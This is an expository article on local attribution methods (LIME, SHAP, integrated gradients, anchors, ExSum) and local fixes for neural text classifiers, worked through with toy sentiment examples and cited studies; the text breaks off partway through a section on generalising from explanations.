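# Local explanations and local fixes in neural text classifiers: what they miss and what they change

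## Text classifiers, explanations and corrections

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. Examples include spam filters and systems that sort news by topic. In sentiment classification, the classes are usually positive and negative, and the texts are often reviews of films, restaurants or products. Most text classifiers are now neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets from examples. Because nobody writes down the rules of such a classifier, people need a method of explanation to find out why it called a favourable review negative, and they can't correct the mistake by editing a line of code.

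Many methods for explaining a text classifier's predictions and correcting its errors work on one text at a time. As a result, an explanation of one prediction may reveal little about how the classifier treats other texts, and a correction aimed at one error may change predictions that were right.

### From a text to a class

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, divide a neural text classifier into a feature extractor, which turns the text into a list of numbers called the feature vector f, and a classification layer, which turns f into a probability for each class:

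p = softmax(Wf + b)

Here W is a table of weights with a row for each class and a column for each feature, and b holds one constant per class. Each class's score is a weighted sum of the features plus its constant. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to 1. Suppose a film review has the feature vector (2, 1, 0.5) and b is zero. The weights are 0.8, −0.6 and 0.4 for the positive class and −0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 for the negative class. The positive score is then 1.6 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.2, and the negative score is −1.0 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23, so the classifier labels the review positive.

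The networks in the *FIND* experiments were convolutional, a design now dated, and had only 30 features. Newer classifiers keep the same last step, a linear layer. Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026) compared sentiment classifiers for Nepali in *NEPSEE*, and each network they trained ends in such a layer. Those networks are encoders, which represent each word based on the words around it. Developers first train an encoder on large amounts of unlabelled text (pretraining) and then adjust its weights on labelled examples of the task (fine-tuning).

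Training repeatedly runs the classifier on labelled texts, compares its probabilities with the right answers, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A learned association is a link that the classifier acquires in this way between a feature of texts and a class, such as between the word "superb" and the positive class. No single weight stores this link, because the network turns the word into a list of numbers, combines it with neighbouring words over several layers, and ends up with small contributions to many features, each of which also responds to other words. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (Vajjala and Shimangaud, 2025) used an encoder with 305 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues conclude that people cannot interpret the numbers inside the feature extractor, and so cannot repair a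 classifier by changing them by hand.

### Measuring the result

Researchers split their labelled texts into three sets. They use the training set to set the model's weights, the development set to decide what to change, and the test set, which they hold back, to measure the outcome. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) uses IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, with 25,000 reviews for training and 12,500 each for development and testing.

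*Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) explains that a separate test set is needed because repeated checks against the same texts lead to overfitting, where the model fits quirks of those texts and does worse on new ones. Even a single choice between models can go wrong if the development set has too few examples of a label. When Baral and colleagues trained encoders to grade sentiment on a five-point scale, their development set contained only one sentence that both annotators had labelled strongly negative. The encoder with the best development score ranked ninth on the test set.

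Scores in this field are usually F1 scores. Precision (P) is the share of the reviews labelled positive that are positive, and recall (R) is the share of the positive reviews that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is closer to the lower of the two than the ordinary average is. If a test set holds 100 positive reviews, and the classifier labels 80 reviews positive and is right about 60 of them, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all classes. A change that corrects the labels of twenty reviews may leave F1 unchanged if the classifier now mislabels twenty others that it had labelled correctly.

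### Explanations and fixes, with examples

Suppose a classifier labels the review "Never dull, and the last act is superb" negative. A local explanation describes why the model made that one prediction. It often takes the form of attributions, which are numbers for how much each word contributed. Here they might be −0.7 for "dull", −0.2 for "never" and +0.5 for "superb", where a minus sign means a push towards the negative class. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods of computing attributions. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across inputs. For the same classifier, it might be the rule that "dull" counts as negative wherever it occurs, even after "never". The attributions above fit that rule, but they fit equally well with a classifier that handles "never dull" correctly in most reviews and got this one wrong.

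Some associations that a classifier learns rest on spurious correlations. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) describes a spurious correlation as a signal in the input that goes with a class but is not a reason for it. If most training reviews that mention subtitles happen to be favourable, a classifier may treat "subtitles" as praise and misjudge "I fell asleep over the subtitles". *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a test in which experimenters deliberately created such a correlation by filtering restaurant reviews so that every review mentioning ambiance was positive and every other review was negative. The model learned to predict positive sentiment when "ambiance" appeared.

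An association can look wrong without being spurious. In *A Case Study of Explaining Unintuitive Features in Sentiment Classification*, Qu, Arguello and Wang describe product reviews in which the word "problems" predicts positive sentiment. Satisfied buyers may well write "no problems", in which case the classifier has learned a real pattern in how buyers write. Distinguishing spurious associations from merely unintuitive ones takes knowledge of the task as well as the model. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model for this. The language model proposes surface patterns that recur in the training texts but are not logically necessary for the classification, and writes each one as a true-or-false test that a computer can run on any text.

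A local fix is a change to a model or its training data made to correct one error or one narrow kind of error. For the review above, a developer might add twenty favourable reviews containing "never dull" to the training set and train the classifier again. The retrained classifier labels the review positive. But it uses the same weights for every other review, and the additions may have weakened the link between "dull" and the negative class so much that it also labels "Dull from start to finish" positive. The global effect of a change is its effect on predictions for all other texts. Interference is the damage that a fix for one kind of text does to predictions on another kind.

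### The debugging loop

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed 15 studies in which people used explanations to find and repair faults in language models, most of them text classifiers. In the common procedure, a system shows people explanations of the model, they give feedback, and the developers or an automatic routine use that feedback to update the model. This process may run once or many times.

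Their worked example is an experiment Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, sorted messages from 20Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts. The collection is full of accidental clues, such as the punctuation habits of people who wrote most of one group's posts. Crowdworkers looked at LIME explanations of ten predictions and marked the words that should not have mattered. The experimenters deleted those words from the training data, retrained the model and repeated the process twice more. The model did better on new texts after each round.

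Other studies vary each step. People may correct labels, adjust the importance of a word, or describe how they would have reasoned. Developers may then alter the training data, steer the retraining, or change the model's parameters directly. In 2020, Smith-Renner and colleagues changed the parameters of a naive Bayes classifier, an older and much simpler model that keeps a separate weight for each word and class. When a person marked a word as support for one class, the researchers raised its weight for that class and cut its weight for the opposite class, each by 20%. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni remark that 20% worked well but that nobody knows why, or whether it is the best choice.

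The 20Newsgroups result shows that local feedback can improve a whole model under favourable conditions. Misleading clues are so common in that dataset that ten explanations will reveal some. The survey cites the objection that the faults in such experiments are often obvious enough to remove with simple text cleaning. It also reports that feedback brought only minor gains when the model was already reasonably good. As of 2021, its authors had not seen the approach widely deployed.

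### How much of the work is local

Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, classified 46 of the 50 papers they reviewed as local and 4 as global. This proportion exaggerates the imbalance because they included only explanations that justify predictions and left out work on a model's general behaviour. They called the low global count unsurprising for that reason. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, surveyed research more broadly, using a language model to classify about 2,000 papers. They found that 57.3% of papers within language-processing research were local, compared with 61.7% outside it. The share rose to 66.5% in healthcare, where patients and therapists care about the individual case.

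Debugging studies favor local explanations even more heavily. Of the 15 studies tabulated in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey, 10 showed people only local explanations, 3 showed both kinds and 2 showed only global explanations. The three that showed both all used naive Bayes, whose word weights people can read directly. The only two studies that used pretrained encoders, already the dominant type of model when the survey appeared, showed only local explanations. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that this is because a global explanation can hardly show a complex model's inner workings in a form people can follow, and because small faults disappear from it. Local explanations keep the detail, but a person has to spend time on every example.

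Two criticisms of this practice recur. Wu and colleagues warn that people who fix the specific errors they see may overlook the global effect of their changes, so that a series of local improvements makes the model worse overall. They tested this with people and programs adding and deleting words in sentiment classifiers, and they limit their conclusion to that activity. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues cite this warning and add that feedback on single predictions can repair only errors related to the examples inspected, leaving other errors hidden in the parameters. For example, if none of the reviews a person inspects mentions subtitles, no explanation will list the word, so nobody will object to it and the model will keep the association through every round of feedback.

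These two claims call for different evidence. Experiments can settle whether local improvements add up to harm for particular models and fixes. It is close to a truism that uninspected problems stay uninspected, so the open question is how many serious problems a sensible choice of examples would miss.

### Text classification in 2025 and 2026

Developers now have two main ways to build a classifier. They can fine-tune an encoder, or they can prompt a general-purpose large language model, asking it in ordinary words to name the class, with or without a few solved examples. Valdes Gonzalez compared both in early 2026. The scores below are macro-F1 in per cent. SST-2 consists of short phrases that express sentiment, and AG News consists of news items in four topics.

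| Dataset | Best fine-tuned encoder | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.84 | 96.45 | 96.48 |
| SST-2 | 94.42 | 91.78 | 94.41 |
| AG News | 94.63 | 91.35 | 90.56 |

Classifying a million film reviews cost about $33 with the best encoder and $1,175 with Claude prompted without examples, which helps explain why encoders are still used. In October 2026 Baral and colleagues found no significant difference on three classes between a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5 (0.896), and the best encoder (0.877), but Claude was clearly ahead on the five-point scale, at 0.838 against 0.734. Vajjala and Shimangaud, using 32 datasets in eight languages, found that prompting without examples did well on sentiment but fell behind trained classifiers on other tasks, and *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025)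 reports much the same division.

A prompted model can also explain its answer in plain language. Among the language-processing papers from 2023 and 2024 that Calderon and Reichart examined, 30.8% of those that used large language models featured such explanations, compared with 10.9% of the rest. These explanations are still local, and researchers consider them unfaithful, meaning that the stated reasons may not be what produced the answer.

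Some faults of the newest systems are visible only across many predictions. In *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026) gave three commercial language models 250 negative and 250 positive French product reviews. Each model classified 99.2% of the negative reviews correctly, but only 91.6% to 94.4% of the positive ones. Depending on the model, 67% to 79% of the misclassified positive reviews contained words such as "mais" (but) or "problème". The study is small, and the researchers sorted the errors by hand without a formal check. An explanation of any one of these errors would show that a word such as "mais" had too much influence, but the models' lean towards the negative class appears only in a count over hundreds of reviews.

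Corrections also still affect more than the errors they target. A prompt applies to every text the model reads, and the table shows that adding examples to it raised Claude's score on SST-2 by 2.6 points but lowered it on AG News by 0.8. Baral and colleagues found a sharper case in three Nepali encoders. By default, the encoders' tokenizers, which split text into pieces before the network reads it, deleted many of the script's vowel signs. Restoring the signs raised one encoder's macro-F1 by 0.084 but lowered another's by 0.095, because that network had seen only text without the signs in pretraining. Research on image classifiers has begun to include such side effects in the score. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models edit a network to fix a stated confusion, and the experimenters count both the targeted errors that the edit corrects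 and the images outside the target that the network classified correctly only before the edit.

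## What a local explanation of one prediction measures

Attribution methods compare a classifier's score for a text with its scores for altered versions of that text. Gradient attribution, LIME and SHAP alter the text in different ways and use different rules to turn the scores into one number per word. A phrase like "the contribution of 'dull'" therefore has no definite meaning unless the writer specifies both the alterations and the rule.

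A toy model with two words shows how much depends on the method. A score above zero means the positive class.

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| "good" | 2 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "not good" | −1.5 |

In this model, "not" reverses the effect of "good". Adding "good" to the empty text raises the score by 2, but adding it to "not" lowers the score by 1.

The simplest method deletes one word at a time and records the drop in the score. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, calls it word omission:

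attribution of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

For "not good", omission gives "good" a score of −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1 and "not" a score of −1.5 − 2 = −3.5. These add up to −4.5, although the text scores only −1.5. Removing either word undoes the reversal, so omission counts the reversal's full effect in both words' scores.

### Gradients

A neural network replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned in training. These numbers can vary continuously, so a program can calculate how fast the score would change if one of them moved slightly. That rate is the gradient. The basic form of gradient attribution multiplies each number in a word's embedding by its gradient and adds up the products:

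attribution of word i = Σₖ xᵢₖ · ∂F/∂xᵢₖ

To apply this to the toy model, let g and n be the strengths of "good" and "not", each between 0 and 1, and let the score be F = 2g − 0.5n − 3gn, which reproduces all four scores in the table. At "not good", where g = n = 1, the gradient is 2 − 3n = −1 for "good" and −0.5 − 3g = −3.5 for "not". Omission gave the same numbers.

A gradient measures how the score responds to very small changes in the input, and the score may be flat there. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets an attribution of zero even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. A review with far more praise than is needed for a positive classification could be in a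 similarly flat region, and every word of praise would then get an attribution near zero.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the toy model, the line runs from g = n = 0 to g = n = 1. The average of 2 − 3α along it is 0.5, and the average of −0.5 − 3α is −2. These attributions add up to −1.5, which equals the text's score minus the baseline's score. This property is called completeness. In practice, a program sums the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. For text, the usual baseline is an embedding of zeros, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that no valid text corresponds to it.

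### LIME

Computing gradients requires access to the network's weights, but *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, a method designed to work with any classifier that returns a score. LIME makes many copies of the text with words removed, gets the classifier's score for each, and fits a simple model that predicts those scores from the words that remain.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out the default procedure. For a text with d distinct words, LIME picks a number s between 1 and d at random and deletes s randomly chosen words, including every repetition of each. It does this 5,000 times. It then chooses the coefficients β that minimise

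Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

Here yᵢ is the classifier's probability for altered text i, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if word j is still in that text and 0 if not. The last term is a small penalty on large coefficients, which hardly matters with 5,000 samples and a few dozen words. The coefficient βⱼ is the attribution of word j. The weight πᵢ makes copies that resemble the original count for more:

πᵢ = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²)

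With the default bandwidth, ν = 0.25, a copy missing a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one missing half gets 0.50, and one missing nine tenths gets 0.02.

Suppose LIME gave the four toy texts equal weight and used no penalty. The best fit would be 0.75, plus 0.5 if "good" is present, minus 2 if "not" is present. This formula misses each of the four true scores by 0.75, because a weighted sum of words can't represent a reversal. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that when a model is highly non-linear even close to the text, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring the misfit on the altered texts and showing it to the user.

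LIME works as users hope on simple models. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, with enough samples, it gives large coefficients to the words that decide the outcome of a small decision tree. For a linear model, each coefficient is close to the model's weight for the word times the word's value in the text. But Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, ν, and the choice can change a coefficient's sign. In one of their examples, the coefficient for "came" is negative when ν is about 0.1 and positive when ν is above 0.2.

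### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for SHAP from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. The words are the players here. Add them to an empty text one at a time, credit each with the change in the score when it arrives, and average over all possible orders. For a text with the set of words N, of size n, this gives

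φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over all sets of words in the text that leave out word i, and v(S) is the score when only the words in S are present.

The words in "not good" can be added in two orders. "Good" adds 2 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average, is +0.5. "Not" adds −0.5 or −3.5, so its value is −2. In the one-word text "good", "good" gets +2. Neither set of values contains the rule that "not" reverses "good". "Not" alone scores only −0.5, but someone who saw only the explanation of "not good" might think that "not" is a strongly negative word and "good" a weakly positive one.

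*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) shows LIME explanations of two predictions by a sentiment classifier, an older, recurrent network. The word "not" counts towards the positive class in one explanation and against it in the other. Both explanations are locally accurate, but a reader who applied the first to the second sentence would misjudge the effect of "not".

The case for Shapley values rests on a theorem by Lundberg and Lee, who proved that no other attributions of this additive kind satisfy three conditions together. The attributions must add up to the difference between the text's score and the baseline's, and missing features must get zero. If a model changes so that a word adds at least as much as before in every context, the word's attribution must not fall. However, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses, the theorem applies only once someone has chosen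 v, which gives a text's score when some of its words are missing. SHAP's original definition uses the model's expected score given the remaining words. On text, according to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), SHAP masks or removes some tokens, the pieces a tokenizer splits text into, and checks how the output changes.

The exact sum is out of reach for most texts, since even 20 words have 1,048,576 subsets. Kernel SHAP therefore scores a sample of subsets and fits a weighted sum of words, as LIME does, but with these weights for a subset of size |z| out of M words:

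π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |z|) × |z| × (M − |z|)]

C(M, |z|) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so the fit must match the model's score on both. In the toy model, the result is exact for "not good" but implies a score of 0.5 for "good" alone, which the model scores as 2.

### Attributing a score to pairs of words

A reversal becomes visible once pairs of words can have attributions of their own. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, measure how much two words i and j do together beyond what they do separately, given a set T of other words:

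δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The index averages this quantity over random orders of the words, where T is the set of words that come before both i and j in each order. "Not good" has no other words, so T is empty and the pair gets −1.5 − 2 + 0.5 + 0 = −3. Each single word keeps the score it has alone.

| Method, applied to "not good" | "good" | "not" | The pair | Sum |
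|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission; gradient times input | −1 | −3.5 | none | −4.5 |
| SHAP; integrated gradients | +0.5 | −2 | none | −1.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | +2 | −0.5 | −3 | −1.5 |

The −3 for the interaction between "not" and "good" more than cancels the +2 for "good". Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that negation in a sentiment classifier should appear as such an interaction, and that a network without one needs fixing. But the −3 applies only to this text and doesn't measure the effect of "not" before "bad".

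Interactions are hard to find because the number of combinations grows steeply with the length of the text. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) note in *SPEX* that earlier methods could handle only about 20 input features. Their method handles about 1,000 by assuming that few combinations matter and choosing the altered texts so that it can identify those few. In "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word methods assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX identifies the double negative. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the models' outputs for randomly masked texts up to 20% better than single-word methods did.

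### Words that are not in the text

A second model gives the same four scores as the first but also subtracts 3 whenever the word "subtitled" appears. The first model does not use that word. On "good, subtitled", the first model gives a score of 2 and the second gives −1, so they predict different classes.

The two models still have identical explanations for "not good". SHAP computes its numbers from the scores of the empty text, "good", "not" and "not good", and the models agree on all four. Omission uses three of those texts, and LIME returns the same coefficients for both models when given the same random draws. Gradient methods query points between embeddings rather than whole texts, but those points involve only "not" and "good" at various strengths. Gradient explanations therefore match too, provided that the penalty on "subtitled" does not change the scores at or around those points.

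Longer texts have the same gap. A 20-token review has about a million subsets of its tokens. BERT, a 2018 encoder still common in this research, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which allows more than 10⁸⁹ sequences of that length. Deletion-based methods never query the classifier on a sequence that contains a token from outside the review.

Some methods substitute new words and so query more texts. To compute what they call anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues replace words with others of the same part of speech, favouring similar ones. An anchor is a rule A, such as "the text contains 'not' and 'bad'", for which the model nearly always repeats its original prediction:

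E[ 1(f(z) = f(x)) ] ≥ τ, averaged over altered texts z that satisfy A

"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" explains a prediction with a rule, which is a set of words from the text. When those words are kept and others are randomly replaced, the classifier should make the same prediction at least a fraction τ of the time, and the paper sets τ to 0.95. A rule can include a combination such as "not bad", and users can tell when it applies by checking whether a text contains its words. Replacing words also leaves a complete sentence of the original length. But the 95% refers to texts that the substitution procedure produces. If the classifier penalizes the word "subtitled", that penalty can lower the figure only if the procedure inserts the word.

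Even if a method tries "subtitled" as a replacement, its explanation may not include the word. Suppose a SHAP-like method replaces "good" with "subtitled" a tenth of the time and otherwise with neutral words that have the same effect on the score as deleting "good". The second model's average score without "good" then falls by 0.3, so the attribution of "good" rises from +0.5 to +0.8. The increase comes from the penalty on "subtitled", but a reader sees only a larger number beside "good".

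SHAP can list an absent word if every word in the vocabulary is a separate input and the method fills in missing inputs with values from a collection of reviews. For a linear term, Lundberg and Lee give the attribution as wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the weight times the difference between the input's value and its average. In the second model, "subtitled" has a weight of −3. If a tenth of reviews contain the word, its absence from "not good" gets an attribution of −3 × (0 − 0.1) = +0.3. The drawback is that the list has an entry for every word in the vocabulary.

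The gap that deletion leaves also exists outside toy models, and it limits what anyone can generalise from several explanations. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove for tabular data that common explanations do not narrow down a model's other predictions unless the model is known to be simple.

### Unfaithful explanations and partial ones

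An explanation is unfaithful if its numbers misdescribe how the model responds to the text and its alterations. The values +0.5 and −2 are faithful, since they are exactly what the Shapley formula gives for either toy model. They are also partial, because they leave out the reversal and can't show what the model does with "subtitled". Better estimation can fix an unfaithful explanation, but it can't add what a faithful one leaves out. That requires either a richer form of explanation, such as scores for pairs of words, or queries on other texts.

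Nguyen measured faithfulness by deleting words from film reviews in the order of their attributions until the classifier's prediction changed. Better attributions should change the prediction sooner. For a small neural network, the average share of words deleted was 68% in random order, 20% using LIME with 500 samples, 6.6% using LIME with 5,000 samples, and 6.4% using either omission or gradients. Much of LIME's error at 500 samples therefore came from querying the classifier too few times.

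A reviewer in that study calls Steve Martin "one of the funniest men alive" but complains that the film has none of his humour. The network labelled the review positive. In the attributions, "funniest" and "hilarious" contribute most to that label, while "disappointment" is among the words that count most against it. This plausibly explains the error, but, as with "never dull", the attributions are equally consistent with a recurring fault and a one-off mistake.

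A partial explanation can still help a developer find accidental clues that a classifier relies on, as it did with 20Newsgroups. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the dataset's posts about Christianity from those about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out texts. An explanation of one prediction listed "Posting" among the important words. They then counted how often the word occurred and found it in 22% of the training posts, 99% of which were about atheism. The explanation gave them reason to suspect a problem, but they needed the count to show that it affected the whole dataset.

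Looking sensible isn't evidence that an explanation is faithful, because if a classifier relies on punctuation, a faithful explanation will highlight punctuation. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) compares three methods on sentiment classification. It finds that integrated gradients highlights words such as "wonderful", while SHAP's attributions often look noisy and a method based on attention, the weights with which a network combines words, tends to highlight punctuation and other structural tokens. The study rates integrated gradients as the clearest of the three. That clarity is useful to a reader, but it doesn't show that the method is more faithful than the other two.

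### Unnatural texts

Deleting words also produces texts that nobody would write. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) note in *Double Trouble* that LIME removes half of the tokens on average, which often badly breaks the grammar. A classifier trained on normal sentences may respond to these fragments in ways unrelated to how it treats real reviews. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) imagine, in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, a classifier that judges every natural text correctly but gives the opposite answer when a text has no verb. Deleting "was" from "The food was nice" then flips the prediction, and the explanation describes behavior that no real review would trigger.

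To check whether the difference affects real encoders, they took 10,000 Wikipedia passages and removed either one sentence or the same number of scattered words. They then compared BERT's internal representations of the altered and original passages by measuring how far one set of points must move to match the other. The distance was 8.6 for scattered words and 4.1 for whole sentences. In another test with four encoders, a simple classifier could distinguish intact passages from those missing five words much more easily than from those missing a sentence. This also held for product reviews, news and online comments.

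That establishes that encoders represent such texts differently, but it is harder to show whether explanations suffer. On a benchmark where the right explanation is the sentence that contains the answer to a question, a method that deletes whole sentences scored 88.6 with 10 queries, while LIME scored 58.0 with 100. However, the benchmark favors the sentence method because the right explanations are whole sentences, and LIME had far fewer queries than its default of 5,000. Rychener and colleagues themselves attribute the higher score to the smaller number of combinations as well as the more natural texts.

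Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have a language model fill the gaps with plausible words. Pham and colleagues examined Input Marginalization, which replaces one word at a time with words BERT predicts and averages the classifier's scores, giving more weight to likelier words. They found no evidence that it beats plain deletion. Removing a single word barely lowers a classifier's accuracy, so there is little to repair. The method is also unfaithful for words that are easy to predict from their context. When "stepping" is removed from "a good stepping stone", BERT gives it a probability of 0.98, so the altered text is nearly always the original and the word's attribution is close to zero. The attribution stayed close to zero even when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights.

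Plausible replacements helped more with LIME, which removes many words at once. They consistently improved its attributions on tests that remove the top-ranked words from the training data and retrain the classifier, but the attributions agreed no better with the words that human annotators had marked as important.

The same study found that a method scores better when the test alters texts in the same way the method does. On SST-2, plain deletion beat Input Marginalization when the test deleted words, and lost to it when the test replaced words using BERT. This bias also weakens Nguyen's comparison, in which omission did well on a test that omits words.

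### Attribution for language-model classifiers

All of this costs more with prompted language models. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) gives the number of queries as the main reason researchers have seldom applied SHAP to them. At the prices Valdes Gonzalez measured, the 5,000 queries in a default LIME explanation of one film review would cost about $6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or somewhat less because the altered reviews are shorter, and about 17 cents with the best encoder. *PLEX* (2025) proposes explaining such classifiers' predictions locally without altered texts.

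Getting a reliable score is also difficult. Gradient methods need the model's weights, which companies don't release for closed models. Deletion-based methods need a number for each altered text, but a prompted model returns words. Kang and colleagues get a number from generated text by measuring how likely the model is to produce its original answer after the alteration. If the answer varies between runs, v(S) has no single value, and a word the model ignores can get credit for chance variation. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show in *llmSHAP* that some ways of applying Shapley values to language models lose guarantees that hold for deterministic models.

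Several attribution methods can agree with one another and still be wrong about what drives a prediction, although researchers sometimes take agreement as a sign that the attributions are right. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on SST-2 with GPT-2 Small, a small, old language model. They attributed its sentiment predictions to 32,768 internal features, which a second network had extracted from one of its layers, then switched features off or amplified them and measured the effects on the model. The attribution methods agreed with one another, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but agreed poorly with the measured effects. Most of the links between attributions and effects disappeared after a correction for the number of comparisons. The experiment tested internal features rather than words, so it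 does not show that word attributions are equally poor.

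## From a handful of explanations to a claim about the model

A RoBERTa encoder fine-tuned on SST-2 labels a favourable film review positive. SHAP gives the word "memorable" in that review an attribution of 0.48 and the word "for" an attribution of −0.02. These attributions come from one review, so they are not enough to conclude that the classifier responds strongly to praise and ignores words like "for" across all reviews.

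Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, point out that people don't judge a classifier's accuracy from a handful of predictions. One correct prediction on a positive review doesn't show that a classifier usually gets positive reviews right, since a coin toss would be right half the time. Developers run the classifier on a test set and count the correct predictions. This classifier gets 97.6% of positive reviews right. ExSum, short for "explanation summary", tests claims about attributions with the same kind of count.

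### Rules and their three scores

An ExSum rule has two parts. The first, a, selects the words the rule applies to, with a(u) equal to 1 if it applies to word u in a particular text and 0 if not. The selection can depend on the word's part of speech, the surrounding text, or a sentiment score, which is a rating of the word's positivity that comes with the dataset. The second part, b, gives the range in which the word's attribution should fall. That range may be fixed or depend on the attributions of other words in the text.

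Zhou and colleagues then turn "The model gives high weight to highly positive words" into the testable claim that every word with a sentiment score above that of "memorable" (0.638) has an attribution between 0.479 and 1. They scale the attributions so that the largest in the test set has size 1.

With e(u) for the attribution of word u, a rule has three scores:

coverage = E[ a(u) ]

validity = E[ 1(e(u) ∈ b(u)) ], averaged over words with a(u) = 1

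sharpness = E[ 1 − P(b(u)) ], averaged over the same words

Coverage is the share of words to which the rule applies, and validity is the share of those words whose attributions fall in the predicted range. P(b(u)) is the share of all attributions that fall in that range. The exact definition leaves out the word's own value, which matters only if one value, such as zero, is very common. The averages come from picking a text at random and then a word within it, so a five-word review counts as much as a fifty-word one.

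A rule can achieve perfect validity by giving a range from −1 to 1, so sharpness penalises wide ranges. One minus sharpness is the validity a rule would have if its words' attributions were picked at random from the whole dataset. A rule is informative only to the extent that its validity exceeds that baseline.

The rule drawn from "memorable" covers 1.6% of words, but only 3.1% of those have attributions in the range it predicts. Just 0.2% of all words have attributions that high, which gives the rule a sharpness of 99.8%. The highly positive words it covers are therefore about fifteen times as likely as words in general to fall in the range. To make the rule hold for 90.4% of its words, Zhou and colleagues had to use a wider range, from −0.01 to 1. That range excludes little more than negative values, and 71.4% of all words fall in it.

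The second half of the reader's conclusion, that the classifier ignores stop words, is somewhat better supported. Stop words are grammatical words such as "the" and "of", and here they include punctuation. If the classifier ignored them, their attributions would be close to zero, but only 64% fall between −0.05 and 0.05. The limit of 0.05 is a choice, and most of the attributions outside it are small compared with the 0.48 for "memorable". An average range of −0.07 to 0.12 covers about 90% of stop words. Even so, some stop words have larger attributions than some strongly positive words.

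### Choosing which explanations to read

A careful reader would look at more than one explanation. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed submodular pick, a way to choose which ones, for someone with time to read only B of them. It first scores each word j by its attributions Wᵢⱼ across all explained texts i:

Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| )

It then looks for the set V of B texts that maximises

c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ × 1(word j has a non-zero attribution in at least one text in V)

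A word counts only once, so a second text that features the same words adds nothing. Finding the best set is computationally hard, but repeatedly adding the text that raises c(V) most guarantees at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the highest possible value.

Suppose we have explanations for three reviews and time to read two. In the first review, "superb" has an attribution of size 0.50 and "dull" has one of 0.36. In the second, "superb" has 0.50 and "plot" has 0.09. In the third, only "subtitles" has an attribution, of size 0.16. The word scores are 1.0 for "superb", 0.6 for "dull", 0.4 for "subtitles" and 0.3 for "plot". The procedure first picks the first review, which is worth 1.6. It then picks the third, which adds 0.4, over the second, which adds only 0.3 because "superb" is already covered.

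### Generalising from 1, 10 or 30 explanations

Zhou and colleagues simulated readers who inspect 1, 10 or 30 explanations, chosen at random or by submodular pick, and generalise from them in one of three ways.

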